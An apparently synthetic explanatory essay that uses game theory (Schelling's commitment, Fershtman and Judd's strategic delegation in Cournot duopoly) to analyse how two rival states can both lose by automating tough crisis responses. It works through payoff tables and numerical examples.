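# When mutual automation of crisis responses leaves both rival states worse off

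## Automated crisis responses as commitments made in advance

Two countries dispute a patch of territory, and each must decide whether to mobilise its army. If both hold back, they will probably divide the land by agreement. If both mobilise, they will probably fight, and war is the worst outcome for both. If only one mobilises, it takes the whole territory without a war, because nobody can then force it out. This case comes from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper to that year's economics prize. In the basic version, each government decides when the crisis arrives. Either could instead commit itself months earlier by building a system that mobilises on a fixed signal and then giving up the power to call it off.

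An automated rule is an instruction that leaders fix before a crisis and that then determines how the state's systems respond, without a fresh decision by those leaders. Its toughness is how far it pushes or holds firm beyond what the leaders would choose in the crisis. Such a rule need not involve machine learning or nuclear weapons, though the nuclear cases are the best known. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union deployed a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter, which monitored for a nuclear attack and passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official if it could not reach the leadership. That system was defensive and kept a person in the chain. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, consider a harsher use, in which Russia invades Estonia and announces that its missiles will launch automatically if NATO steps in. They think most leaders are unlikely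 to go that far, but they can see why some would want to.

Automating a crisis response is attractive because a rival who faces a rule nobody can call off has reason to give way. But the rival can reason the same way, and if both governments bind themselves, both can end up worse off than if neither had. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed the same pattern in business in 1987, when they found that competing owners can both lose profit by giving their managers aggressive incentives.

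### Why giving up a choice can help

The idea that a bargainer gains by losing options goes back to *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the American economist Thomas Schelling (1956). He considered disputes in which more for one side means less for the other, but both would take a poor deal over none. Each side knows the other would retreat if it had to, so neither can be expected to hold any position. Schelling's solution was for one side to make a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

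Schelling's example is a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he merely says that he will go no higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. His claim that he will go no higher is now true, and a seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept. In a phrase Schelling borrowed from accident law, the buyer has left the seller with the "last clear chance" to avoid a breakdown.

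The trick works only if the seller can see the bet and the buyer cannot get out of it. Schelling noticed that the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. A military system with a hidden off switch has the same weakness. Automation is also hard to prove to a rival. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that states are unlikely to share the source code of a launch system, and that if automation brings leverage, states have a motive to pretend they have automated.

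One of the commitment devices Schelling listed is an agent whose instructions are visible and difficult or impossible to change. Using such an agent is a form of strategic delegation, which means handing a decision to an agent with different aims or instructions to change how a rival behaves. Schelling had negotiators and messengers in mind, but an automated rule fits the description well enough.

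Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) called this class of tactics "strategic moves". A strategic move influences the other side's choice in one's own favour by changing what the other side expects one to do. It may consist of making some of one's own outcomes worse and none better. Schelling also imagined a "little black box" with a roulette wheel inside. Its owner sets it going and shows the Russians that each day it has a known chance of provoking total war, that it will run until they meet his demands, and that he cannot stop it. In a footnote, he remarked that the more automatic the mechanism is, the less reason the enemy has to test the owner's nerve by waiting. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, applies the box to automated nuclear retaliation. He accepts that a response that depends only on the adversary's actions, and that the adversary understands,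 leaves less ambiguity and so should deter better, but he judges the risks too great for the bargaining gain.

### A payoff table and its vocabulary

Game theorists represent a crisis as a table of payoffs, numbers for how much each side values each outcome. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives an example with two generals who both think war undesirable, but would each rather be ready for it than face occupation. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

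| | B prepares for peace | B prepares for war |
|---|---|---|
| A prepares for peace | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A prepares for war | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If B prepares for peace, A's best response is peace, since 4 beats 3. If B prepares for war, A's best response is war, since 2 beats 0. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions that are best responses to each other, so neither side gains by changing its action alone. This table has two equilibria, peace with peace and war with war. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual reason for taking equilibria seriously. If everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would prefer to do something else, and the prediction would fail.

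A third possibility is a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between the two actions. Suppose B prepares for peace with probability *r*. Preparing for peace then gives A an average payoff of 4*r*, and preparing for war gives 3*r* + 2(1 − *r*), or 2 + *r*. The two are equal when *r* is 2/3. If both generals prepare for peace with this probability, each can expect a payoff of 8/3, about 2.7, and both prepare for war one time in nine. The generals don't have to actually choose at random, because the probabilities can stand for each side's uncertainty about the other.

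An outcome is Pareto inferior if it is worse for every player than some other available outcome. Mutual war, which gives each general 2, is Pareto inferior to mutual peace, which gives each 4. Mutual war is still an equilibrium because a general who alone switched to peace would get 0 instead of 2.

### Adding a stage before the crisis

A strategic move adds a stage before a game like the one in this table. Collins explains in *Strategic moves and commitment* that the player first makes the move and then plays the original game. For states that can automate their crisis responses, the first stage is the commitment stage, in which each state chooses its automated rule or chooses to have none. The second is the crisis stage, in which the rules or the leaders act, and by then each side knows what the other chose.

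One solves such a game by backward induction, a method Slantchev (2014) teaches for international crises in *National Security Strategy*. One works out what would happen in the last stage after every possible first stage, then asks what each side, anticipating those outcomes, would choose in the first. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the players' plans form a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every part of it that begins at a later point. Requiring equilibrium in these later parts rules out threats that a player would not carry out when the time came.

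In the territorial dispute, suppose that only Country 1 can commit itself in advance, but it has not yet done so. It warns that it will mobilise if Country 2 does. If Country 2 mobilises anyway, Country 1 must choose between probable war and losing the territory. It stands down because war is worse. Country 2 can foresee this, so the warning does not deter it.

Country 1 can now adopt a rule to mobilise if and only if Country 2 does. The analysis again starts from the end, where Country 2 holds back because mobilising would probably lead to war, while holding back would probably lead to a division of the land. Country 2 would take everything if Country 1 simply renounced mobilisation, so Country 1 adopts the rule. Both countries then hold back, and the rule never triggers mobilisation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls the result a balance of terror.

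Under a tougher rule, Country 1 would mobilise whatever Country 2 did. Country 2 would then have to choose between war and giving up the land, and with these payoffs it would give up the land. Country 1 prefers this to the peaceful division, so if only one state can commit, it has a reason to go beyond deterrence. But if both states can commit and neither sees the other's choice in time, both may install the tough rule, and by the crisis stage no one can prevent the war.

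Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, analyse a model of this sort in which two rival states each try to bind themselves to a demand. If both succeed, they end up in a war that neither set out to fight. Their historical example, which involves no machines, is the dispute over the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s. The French and British governments sent expeditions and built forts there to claim the territory. Local commanders then did things that neither government had foreseen, the forces clashed, and neither side found it possible to back down.

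### Four kinds of crisis

Whether two tough rules do any damage depends on the payoffs in the crisis stage, and four standard games cover most of what follows.

The territorial dispute is a game of chicken, named after two drivers who race towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Each side does best to hold firm if its rival will yield and to yield if its rival will not, and a crash is the worst result for both.

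In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by holding firm whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both hold firm than if they both hold back. The territorial dispute becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a country would rather fight than be humiliated by standing by while its rival mobilises.

The two generals in the table are playing a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Each side wants peace if it can count on the other to keep it. Baliga and Sjöström argue that fear and distrust trigger aggression in a stag hunt, whereas a lack of fear triggers it in chicken.

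In a war of attrition, each side decides how long to hold on. Both take losses for as long as the contest lasts, and the side that holds out longer wins the prize. Myerson describes a similar game between two claimants to a valuable asset. Each loses something whenever both claim it, and they try again until one claims it and the other defers.

### What "worse off" is measured against

Comparing a war with the best settlement the two sides might have reached does not help us judge automation, because the war is worse whether ministers or machines began it. Baliga and Sjöström treat war as a costly lottery in which the winner takes the whole prize. Suppose the prize is worth 1, each side has an even chance of winning, and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. War is then worth 0.4 to each side and an equal split is worth at least 0.5, so war is Pareto inferior to the split.

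Mutual automation leaves both states worse off only if each state's expected payoff is lower when both follow automated rules than in the no-automation baseline, where both leave the crisis to their leaders. The comparison uses expected payoffs because leaders also blunder into wars, and the baseline has to include that risk.

In the generals' table, the harm done by automation depends on what the leaders would have done without it. Suppose that both states install rules that prepare for war, so that each gets 2. If their leaders would have kept the peace, each state would have got 4, so automation has halved both payoffs. If mutual suspicion would have driven the leaders to prepare for war anyway, each would have got 2, and the rules have harmed neither state. If the leaders would have played the mixed equilibrium, each state loses about 0.7. So when a crisis has several equilibria, anyone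 who blames automation must also say which one the leaders would have reached. That is open to dispute even in a table this small. Schelling thought peace the most plausible outcome for rational players who know each other's payoffs and make no mistakes, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that not all game theorists agree.

A government deciding whether to automate takes its rival's choice as given and asks whether adopting its own automated rule would leave it better off. This differs from a comparison with the baseline, so both governments can answer yes and still end up worse off than in the baseline. If one state ends up better off than in the baseline and the other worse off, that is a different problem.

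### Harm without error or haste

Most warnings about military automation concern machines that fail or act too fast. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* warns of both. Autonomous weapons can cut the time between detecting a target and firing on it from minutes to seconds, which leaves people little time to deliberate, and an AI system working from incomplete or misleading data can misread what an adversary is doing. Schwartz and Horowitz add the risk of hacking, and recall Cold War false alarms that could have led to retaliation if a person had not caught the error. These dangers are serious but separate from the mechanism at issue here. Baliga and Sjöström likewise treat wars that start because a faulty warning system convinces a country it is already under attack as a separate case.

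Two tough rules can lead to war without any malfunction. If each government has ordered its system to mobilise whatever the other side does, both armies will mobilise and the countries will probably fight, even if every sensor is accurate, nobody has tampered with the software, and each system waits a week before acting. Better sensors would not prevent this, and more reliable machinery might make it worse, since a breakdown on one side could be the last thing that keeps the armies from fighting. Leaders' reluctance at the moment of decision no longer restrains either side. In Schelling's account of such threats, the person who makes one has no incentive to carry it out, either before or after the event, and a binding rule works by making that reluctance irrelevant.

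A government may install a fast system intending to overrule it, then find in a crisis that it has only seconds to do so. If that is too little time, the system binds the government as firmly as a deliberate commitment would, and the rival may not have known beforehand that the government would be bound.

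## Why competing firms both lose by giving managers aggressive incentives

The standard proof that two rivals can both lose by binding themselves in advance is about companies. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) studies two firms that make the same product and compete by choosing how much to produce, which economists call Cournot competition. Each firm has an owner who cares only about profit and a manager who decides the output. Before the managers compete, each owner decides how much to reward the manager for sales as well as profit.

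Writing the contracts corresponds to the commitment stage, and competing in the market to the crisis stage. Delegating here means giving a manager an aim other than profit. An owner who tells a manager to maximise profit gets the same result as one who runs the firm in person, so both cases count as no delegation and serve as the baseline.

Schelling observed that openly giving authority to a military commander of known motives can make a threat credible. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm*, applied this idea to business. His simplest example is a monopolist facing a possible newcomer. Sharing the market would be more profitable than fighting, so a profit-minded manager's threat to fight isn't credible, but a manager known to enjoy a fight could keep the newcomer out and earn the owner more. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, analysed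 much the same problem as Fershtman and Judd did that year. Vickers rewarded managers for output and the others rewarded them for revenue, but Delbono, Lambertini and Marattin (2015), in *Strategic Delegation under Cost Asymmetry*, explain that all three models are equivalent.

### What the contract tells the manager to do

Each owner chooses a weight, α, and the manager then maximises

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue.

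When α is 1, the manager cares only about profit. The lower α is, the more the manager cares about sales. Fershtman and Judd let owners choose any value of α, including a negative one, which would penalise the manager for profit.

This sum is a target and need not equal the manager's pay. The manager receives a fixed amount plus some multiple of the target, and the owner sets the fixed amount so that the job pays what the manager could earn elsewhere. The manager therefore costs the same whatever the value of α, so the owner can choose α purely for its effect on the market.

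Fershtman and Judd assume that each manager knows both contracts before choosing an output. They argue that firms rarely change these contracts and that managers who compete repeatedly would learn each other's incentives. Each owner also wants the rival's manager to know the contract, just as Schelling's house buyer needs the seller to see his bet. They also assume that a contract depends only on the firm's own sales and profit, because a firm knows its own results better than its rival's and paying a manager to raise a competitor's profit might be illegal. With a wider choice of contracts, delegation can even support cooperation, as Fershtman, Judd and Ehud Kalai showed in 1991.

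### How the managers compete

The price is *p* = *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the two firms' total output. The number *a* is the price at which demand dries up, and *b* is how much the price falls for each extra unit on the market. Each unit costs *c* to make, so a firm that makes *q* units has revenue *pq* and profit (*p* − *c*)*q*. With these in the manager's target, it simplifies to

(*p* − α*c*)*q*.

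A manager with weight α therefore behaves exactly like a profit-maximiser whose unit cost is α*c* instead of *c*, so a manager rewarded for sales treats production as cheaper than it is.

Given the rival's output *q*₂, manager 1 does best by producing

*q*₁ = (*a* − *bq*₂ − α₁*c*) / 2*b*.

Suppose that *a* is 40, *b* is 1 and *c* is 10. A manager told to maximise profit then makes 15 − *q*₂/2 units, while a manager with a weight of 0.4 makes 18 − *q*₂/2. The lower weight adds three units whatever the rival does, so the best-response line shifts outward without changing slope. Either manager still cuts output by half a unit for each extra unit they expect from the rival.

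That reaction gives each owner a way to influence the other firm. The two managers' best responses meet where

*q*₁ = (*a* − 2α₁*c* + α₂*c*) / 3*b*,

and the price is (*a* + α₁*c* + α₂*c*) / 3. If owner 1 lowers α₁ by 0.1 in the example, firm 1 makes two-thirds of a unit more and firm 2 makes one-third of a unit less, though nothing has changed inside firm 2.

### What one owner gains by acting alone

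If neither owner delegates, each firm makes 10 units, the price is 20 and each firm earns 100. Suppose now that owner 1 can choose a weight but owner 2 is certain to stay with profit. By backward induction, the profit that owner 1 can expect from each choice is

(*a* + α₁*c* + α₂*c* − 3*c*)(*a* − 2α₁*c* + α₂*c*) / 9*b*,

and setting its derivative to zero gives the best weight,

α₁ = 3/2 − *a*/4*c* − α₂/4.

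When α₂ is 1, owner 1 chooses a weight of 0.25. Firm 1 then makes 15 units and firm 2 makes 7.5. The price falls to 17.50, firm 1 earns 112.5 and firm 2 earns 56.25.

Firm 1's extra output would have lowered its profit if firm 2 had kept making 10 units, because the price would have dropped to 15 and firm 1 would have earned only 75. The contract raises firm 1's profit because firm 2's manager, facing a rival who is bound to produce a lot, cuts output to 7.5 units.

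Firm 1 is now in the position of a Stackelberg leader, a firm that sets its output first and leaves its rival to adjust. The managers choose their outputs at the same time, but the contract was already in place. Scrimitore, in *Managerial Incentives and Stackelberg Equilibria in Oligopoly*, credits Vickers with showing that one-sided delegation produces the same outcome as Stackelberg leadership.

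### What happens when both owners do it

When the firms have equal costs and both owners can delegate, they face the same problem and choose the same weight. Replacing both α₁ and α₂ with α in the owner's formula gives

α = 1 − (*a* − *c*) / 5*c*,

which is 0.4 in the example. Each manager makes 12 units, the price falls to 16, and each firm earns 72. Neither owner goes as low as 0.25, because pushing harder pays less when the rival's manager is also aggressive.

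The table shows the profits, with firm 1's first. They come from Delbono and colleagues' general version, in which an owner who delegates chooses the best weight given whether the other owner also delegates.

| | Owner 2 does not delegate | Owner 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 does not delegate | 100, 100 | 56.25, 112.5 |
| Owner 1 delegates | 112.5, 56.25 | 72, 72 |

Delegating is the dominant choice because each owner earns more by delegating, whatever the other does. If owner 2 does not delegate, owner 1 earns 112.5 by delegating and 100 by not delegating. If owner 2 delegates, owner 1 earns 72 by delegating and 56.25 by not delegating. The owners therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, since both delegate and earn 72 each, when they would earn 100 each if neither delegated.

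An owner who regrets the result cannot fix it alone. If owner 2 has already committed to a weight of 0.4 and owner 1 goes back to rewarding only profit, firm 1 makes 8 units and earns 64, down from 72, while firm 2 earns 112.

In general, each firm earns (*a* − *c*)²/9*b* without delegation and 2(*a* − *c*)²/25*b* when both owners delegate. Profit is therefore 28 per cent lower when both delegate, whatever the values of *a*, *b* and *c*, provided that the two firms have the same costs and both stay in business. If only one owner delegates, that owner's firm earns 12.5 per cent more than it would without delegation, and the other firm earns almost 44 per cent less.

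Customers benefit from the owners' loss, because they buy 24 units instead of 20 and pay less for each. Fershtman and Judd count this as a gain in efficiency. If the owners could have agreed to make 7.5 units each, both would have earned 112.5, which is more than they earn in ordinary competition between profit-seeking firms. Delegation leaves them with less than ordinary competition does.

The size of the distortion depends on the cost of production. If the unit cost in the example fell from 10 to 5, the formula would give a weight of −0.4, and each manager would act as if each unit produced earned a subsidy of 2.

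Fershtman and Judd thought the idea applied well beyond managers. A sales manager might overpay salespeople at the margin if that led a competitor's salespeople to work less. They also cited work by James Brander and Barbara Spencer in which a government changes its own firms' incentives to influence how foreign firms behave. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) extends the worry to people who choose the preferences of AI agents that bargain for them, and warns of a "race to the bottom".

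### When one firm can come out ahead

Both owners are certain to lose only if their firms have equal costs. Fershtman and Judd said only that both would often lose when costs are unequal. Delbono and colleagues later argued that the prisoner's dilemma survives unequal costs, but they proved this only within a limited range. Colombo (2019), in *Strategic delegation under cost asymmetry revised*, disputed that range and showed that if the firms' costs differ enough, the more efficient firm is better off when both delegate.

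Under Fershtman and Judd's formulas, a firm with much lower costs than its rival can earn more when both delegate than when neither does. Suppose *a* stays at 40 and firm 1's unit cost at 10, but firm 2's unit cost rises to 18. Without delegation, the firms earn about 160 and 22. When both delegate, firm 1's owner chooses a weight on profit of 0.08 and firm 2's owner chooses 0.93, which is close to plain profit-seeking. Firm 1 makes 18.4 units and firm 2 makes 2.4, for profits of about 169 and 3. Firm 1's owner has used the manager's incentives to take most of the market and has no reason to want delegation abolished.

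An advantage in quality can do the same. Buchen, Hartmann and Palermo (2021), in *Our product is unique*, analysed owners who hire managers who overestimate how distinctive the firm's product is. When one product is sufficiently better and the two are close substitutes, the firm with the better product gains even though both owners delegate, while the other firm never gains when both delegate.

### Why the owners do not simply fix their outputs

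In the model so far, owners can shape what a manager wants but cannot order a particular output. Suppose they could also write a contract that forces the manager to make exactly 10 units, and that everyone knew demand and costs in advance. If owner 1 does so, owner 2 cannot change firm 1's output, and firm 2's most profitable reply is to make 10 units as well. Each firm then earns 100, and the no-delegation outcome has become an equilibrium.

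Mutual delegation remains an equilibrium too. If owner 2 has set a weight of 0.4, owner 1 can earn at most 72, either by ordering 12 units or by also setting a weight of 0.4. But owner 2 would stay with 0.4 only if owner 1 also used the flexible contract, because against a fixed order for 12 units, firm 2 would earn more by making 9.

One of the two equilibria is better for both owners, and Fershtman and Judd expect the owners to recognise their common interest and choose it. They concede that the harmful equilibrium loses much of its appeal without uncertainty, so their case for taking it seriously depends on what owners do not know when they write the contracts.

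Suppose *a* is equally likely to be 30 or 50, and only the managers learn which before they produce. If both owners fix output at 10, each firm earns nothing in the weak market and 200 in the strong one, for an average of 100. If either owner instead tells the manager to maximise profit while the rival stays at 10, that manager will make 5 units in the weak market and 15 in the strong one. The firm will then earn 125 on average, so fixed outputs are no longer an equilibrium.

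Letting a manager respond to demand is valuable, but that manager also responds to the rival firm, so the rival's owner again gains from an aggressive contract. Both owners end up with a weight of 0.4 and average earnings of about 83. They would have averaged 111 with two profit-maximising managers, and 100 even with two rigid contracts.

Uncertainty about costs also leads owners to set somewhat less aggressive incentives. In the example, suppose each firm's unit cost is equally likely to be 7 or 13, independently of the other's. The equilibrium weight then rises from 0.40 to about 0.47, which is closer to profit-seeking. An owner has to choose one weight for every cost the manager may face, and a strong reward for sales can be expensive when costs are high. If the two firms' costs rise and fall together, the owners distort incentives a little more.

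### Contracts that leave less choice, or come too late

In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners can set α to any value. Brady (2025), in *Sales or Profits?*, thinks it would be hard to run a real organisation on a precise mixture of sales and profit, so in his model each firm must pursue one or the other, and its managers choose which. His calculations use *a* = 25 and *b* = 1, and the resulting game depends on the unit cost.

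At a cost of 6, he finds a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm earns about 40 if both pursue profit and 19 if both pursue sales. At a cost of 8, the game becomes chicken. If only one firm pursues sales, it earns 33 and its rival earns 9, but if both do, each earns less than 3. At a cost of 9, a firm gains nothing by pursuing sales, even against a rival that pursues profit, and neither firm does so.

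Delbono and colleagues had criticised an earlier model for limiting owners to the same two extremes, because owners who could choose a mixture would have ended up in a prisoner's dilemma. The objection is sound where people can adjust incentives finely, but Brady's result is more useful where they can only switch an aggressive policy on or off. The same underlying contest can therefore be a prisoner's dilemma or a game of chicken, depending on how finely each side can set its commitment.

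The outcome also depends on timing. Kim and Kwon (2017), in *Strategic delegation and second mover advantage in duopoly*, considered a firm that signs its manager's contract and fixes its output before its rival does either. The second firm's owner could still hire an aggressive manager, but the first firm's output can no longer change, so aggression would only reduce the second firm's profit. Both owners tell their managers to maximise profit. With the numbers used earlier, the first firm earns 112.5 and the second earns 56.25, the same profits as if only the first owner had delegated.

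Kim and Kwon also let both owners sign contracts at the same time while the managers still produce one after the other. The advantage then passes to the firm that produces last. Its owner rewards sales, and the other manager sees the contract and produces less. In the example, the late producer earns 75 and the early one earns 50, both less than the 100 each would earn with simultaneous production and no delegation.

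### What real firms reward

Some companies do pay their executives for something other than profit. In *Strategic incentives for market share*, Ritz (2005) examined the pay reports of American car makers and investment banks. General Motors tied its annual awards for 2003 partly to market share, and its pay committee described the targets as very aggressive. Ford, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch also listed market share as a basis for rewards. By June 2005, General Motors was giving buyers discounts averaging $7,032 a vehicle. Ritz links the car industry's thin profits to incentives of this kind.

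Ritz calls this evidence suggestive but selective. The reports show that boards rewarded market share while saying they wanted to maximise the firm's value, which fits the theory, but not that they did so to make competitors retreat, or that competitors retreated.

In Ritz's model, a contract can make a manager more aggressive, as in Fershtman and Judd's model, and also less likely to back down when a rival expands. A reward for market share has both effects. It gives the manager more reason to defend the firm's position against an expanding rival, and Ritz finds that owners would choose it over a reward for revenue. The two firms still face a prisoner's dilemma, but they lose less because each has less to gain from aggression.

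### More than two firms, and competition in price

With *n* identical firms and no uncertainty, Fershtman and Judd's model gives a weight of

α = 1 − (*n* − 1)(*a* − *c*) / (*n*² + 1)*c*.

A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it sets α to 1. In the example, α is 0.4 with two or three firms and about 0.73 with ten. It approaches 1 as the number of firms grows, because each firm becomes too small a part of the market for its contract to affect the others much. Strong distortions therefore occur in markets with a few large competitors.

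The harm does not fade at the same rate. With ten firms, each would earn about 7.4 without delegation but only 0.9 with it. Competition has already made their profit margins so thin that a modest increase in output removes most of what is left. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) likewise concludes that all the firms would prefer a market where none of them delegates.

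If the firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices, owners reward restraint instead, and both firms earn more than they would without delegation. Each owner wants a manager who will charge a high price, because the rival's manager will then raise prices too.

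## Carrying the result over from managers to military machines

A government that automates its crisis responses is much like the owner of a firm. The automated system corresponds to the manager, and its toughness to the reward for sales. Like the owner, the government can gain from a tough system if the other side backs down.

### Pressure in place of output

With suitable payoffs, even the numbers carry over. Suppose each state decides how much pressure to apply in a dispute, perhaps by moving troops forward or keeping ships in contested waters. If a state applies *x* units and its rival applies *y*, its payoff is

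30*x* − *x*(*x* + *y*).

Each unit of pressure brings a gain of 30, minus a danger that grows with the total pressure from both sides. This payoff is an illustration, chosen to match the earlier example, in which each firm earned 30 minus total output on every unit it sold. Nobody has measured such payoffs in a real crisis.

A system with toughness *t* acts as if each unit of pressure brought a gain of 30 + *t*, so its best response is (30 + *t* − *y*)/2. If leaders handle the crisis themselves, *t* is 0, and each state applies 10 units and gets 100. If only one state can automate, it does best with a toughness of 7.5. It then applies 15 units and gets 112.5, while its rival's leaders cut back to 7.5 units and get 56.25. If both can automate, each chooses a toughness of 6, applies 12 units and gets 72.

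These payoffs probably understate the harm. Under the formula, a state that applies no pressure gets zero however hard its rival pushes, like a firm that leaves the market. But in a border dispute, a rival can still harm a country that stops pushing. Suppose each unit of a rival's pressure also lowers a state's payoff by 5, whatever the state does. Without automation, leaders would still apply 10 units each and get 50. With automation, both states would choose a toughness of 9, apply 13 units and end up with −13.

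### The premises behind the analogy

This algebra shows what would follow if crises had that form. Nobody appears to have published a formal model in which two rival states both hand their crisis responses to machines. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) gives a general model of AI systems acting for several people, but the people in it cannot act for themselves, so it leaves out a leader who steps in. The case for military machines therefore rests on an analogy with five premises:

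1. Each government sets its rule before the crisis.
2. Neither government can rewrite or suspend its rule in time.
3. Each state knows the other's rule when the crisis comes.
4. Toughness comes in degrees.
5. A state that faces a tougher rival does best to ease off.

### Rules set before the crisis

Armed forces already use weapons with preset responses. Leys (2018) gives two examples in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*. The Phalanx is a gun that defends American warships against missiles. Its crew can set it to fire automatically, because they could lose the ship while waiting for a person's approval. The CAPTOR is a torpedo that lies underwater until it detects the sound of an enemy vessel. Erskine and Miller (2026) think in *Computer says, "war"* that automated self-defence could in effect delegate the start of a war to a machine, for example through an automated response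 to a cyberattack.

A preset response need not be tough. When a ship's Phalanx gun shoots down an incoming missile, it does what the captain would have done with more time, so its toughness is zero and the enemy has no new reason to give way.

Leys's Korean scenario comes closer to a tough rule. The United States replaces its soldiers on the border with robotic sentries, and South Korea begins to doubt that Washington would fight for it, since no Americans would die in the first attack. To remove the doubt, Washington could program weapons to strike North Korean targets once enough of the North's troops crossed the border. Such a system would be tougher than a president who would hesitate at that moment. Governments may buy such systems for speed or to spare soldiers' lives, but the effect on a rival depends on what the systems will do.

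### Whether leaders can override the system

The obvious objection is that leaders could switch the system off. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) accept in *Out of the Loop* that people would still have to design an automated launch system, activate it and perhaps refrain from overriding it. In a later version of their survey scenario, they removed the statement that a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might well include an override.

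Leaders would also have good reason to use one. Suppose one state in the illustration has a toughness of 7.5 and its rival has eased off to 7.5 units. The first state's leaders would now do best to ease off too, from 15 units to 11.25, which would raise their payoff from 112.5 to about 127. A rival that expects this has no reason to ease off in the first place. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the same point about AI agents in general. People may believe an agent's commitment only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives its owner more reason to hand over control.

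An unreliable override weakens the commitment but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose there is an even chance that the leaders will regain control, and the rival must act before it knows whether they have. The rival then eases off by 1.25 units, instead of the 2.5 it would if the leaders could not override the rule. The state with the automated rule gets about 106 on average, which is less than the 112.5 it would get with no override but more than the 100 it would get without a rule.

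An override that always works can also leave the commitment intact if the leader would suffer enough for using it. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models a defender who suffers a penalty for backing down after a threat, such as a loss of support at home. In one numerical example, a defender with little at stake can expect to lose 1.02 by fighting and nothing by giving up the territory, so the penalty must reach 1.02 before the defender would rather fight. A smaller penalty can leave room for bluffing, and a challenger who suspects a bluff may attack a defender who will in fact fight. The paper considers political penalties, but the same reasoning applies to a leader who would be publicly humiliated by switching off a much-advertised machine.

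A government could instead make an override physically impossible. In the Korean scenario, Leys says the weapons would have to cut off all communication with American commanders once they decided to strike. Another of his scenarios shows the danger of losing communication. During a war with China, the United States sends out autonomous submersibles with orders to sink Chinese warships, then loses the satellites it needs to contact them. Two weeks later the UN arranges a ceasefire, but a submersible that has not received the news sinks a cruiser. American officials admit they cannot call the others back, and China breaks off negotiations.

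The submersibles add to the danger and also weaken the bargaining case for irrevocable rules. A threat persuades a rival to yield only if yielding will bring peace. The rival has less to gain by yielding if a system might keep attacking afterward.

### What the rival has to know

Toughness that a rival does not know about does more harm than good. If one state secretly installs a toughness of 7.5, its rival will keep applying 10 units. The first state's system will apply 13.75, and that state will get about 86 instead of 100.

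Proving that a system exists is hard, partly because its code is secret. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a rival may doubt the claim because leaders hate to give up control over such decisions. They think the claim would be more believable from an autocrat who distrusts the army, or from a government that is losing a war and needs to gamble. Spies and intercepted messages might also confirm it. Even a modest chance that nobody can stop a nuclear launch may be enough to make the rival reconsider.

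A rule that a rival can predict may also work poorly in combat. Leys argues that a perfectly predictable autonomous weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable one. A government could try to make the trigger for a response simple and public while keeping the software that carries it out secret. But Leys doubts that even a weapon's owner could always foresee when it would fire the first shot.

A rival might also prefer not to know what automated response a state has committed to. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, AI agents can make their commitments verifiable, but they can also close the channels through which they would learn about each other's commitments. The model is not about states, but a government could use the same tactic. If it cannot learn about a rival's rule, the rule gives it no reason to yield, but it may then trigger a response that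 it could have avoided.

### Degrees of toughness and the rival's reply

A government can adjust a rule by setting how many troops must cross a border before the system responds, how long the delay is and how large the response is. Sawada and colleagues point to the American DEFCON system, which links levels of threat to prepared military measures. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Soviets would notice at once if the United States lowered its state of alert. DEFCON levels guide human commanders, but an automated rule could have similar steps.

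Other commitments are all-or-nothing. A nuclear missile either launches or stays in its silo, and a small launch may be as unthinkable as a large one. As with Brady's firms, this restriction can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken.

The most doubtful of the five premises is that a rival will ease off. In the illustration, leaders reduce their pressure by half a unit for every extra unit they expect from the other side. If they instead met pressure with more pressure, each government would have reason to choose restraint, as firms do when they compete on price.

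### Orders in place of incentives

One objection is that a machine, unlike a manager, follows instructions without incentives, so a government has no need to give it distorted aims. Two governments could each order exactly 10 units of pressure and get a payoff of 100, just as the firms' owners could order fixed outputs.

As with the firms, that solution fails when future conditions are uncertain enough. A government probably knows less about its next crisis than a firm knows about next year's market, so it will want a system that responds to circumstances, including the rival's behaviour. The rival can then gain by making its own system tougher.

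The difference between orders and incentives is also smaller when machines learn, because programmers give a learning system a goal and it works out its own actions. A toughness of 6 then means setting the value of a unit of pressure at 36 in the system's goal, when the government values it at 30.

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies this kind of false reporting. In the model, several people each use a learning program to play a game repeatedly for them, as in online auctions and automated trading. Each program adjusts its play so that, over time, it does about as well as the best single action would have done. Kolumbus and Nisan found that users generally have an incentive to misreport their aims to their own programs. The result concerns online markets and repeated play, whereas a war may happen only once. But it shows that owners can have a reason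 to misreport their aims even to a machine that obeys them.

### Countries that choose warlike leaders

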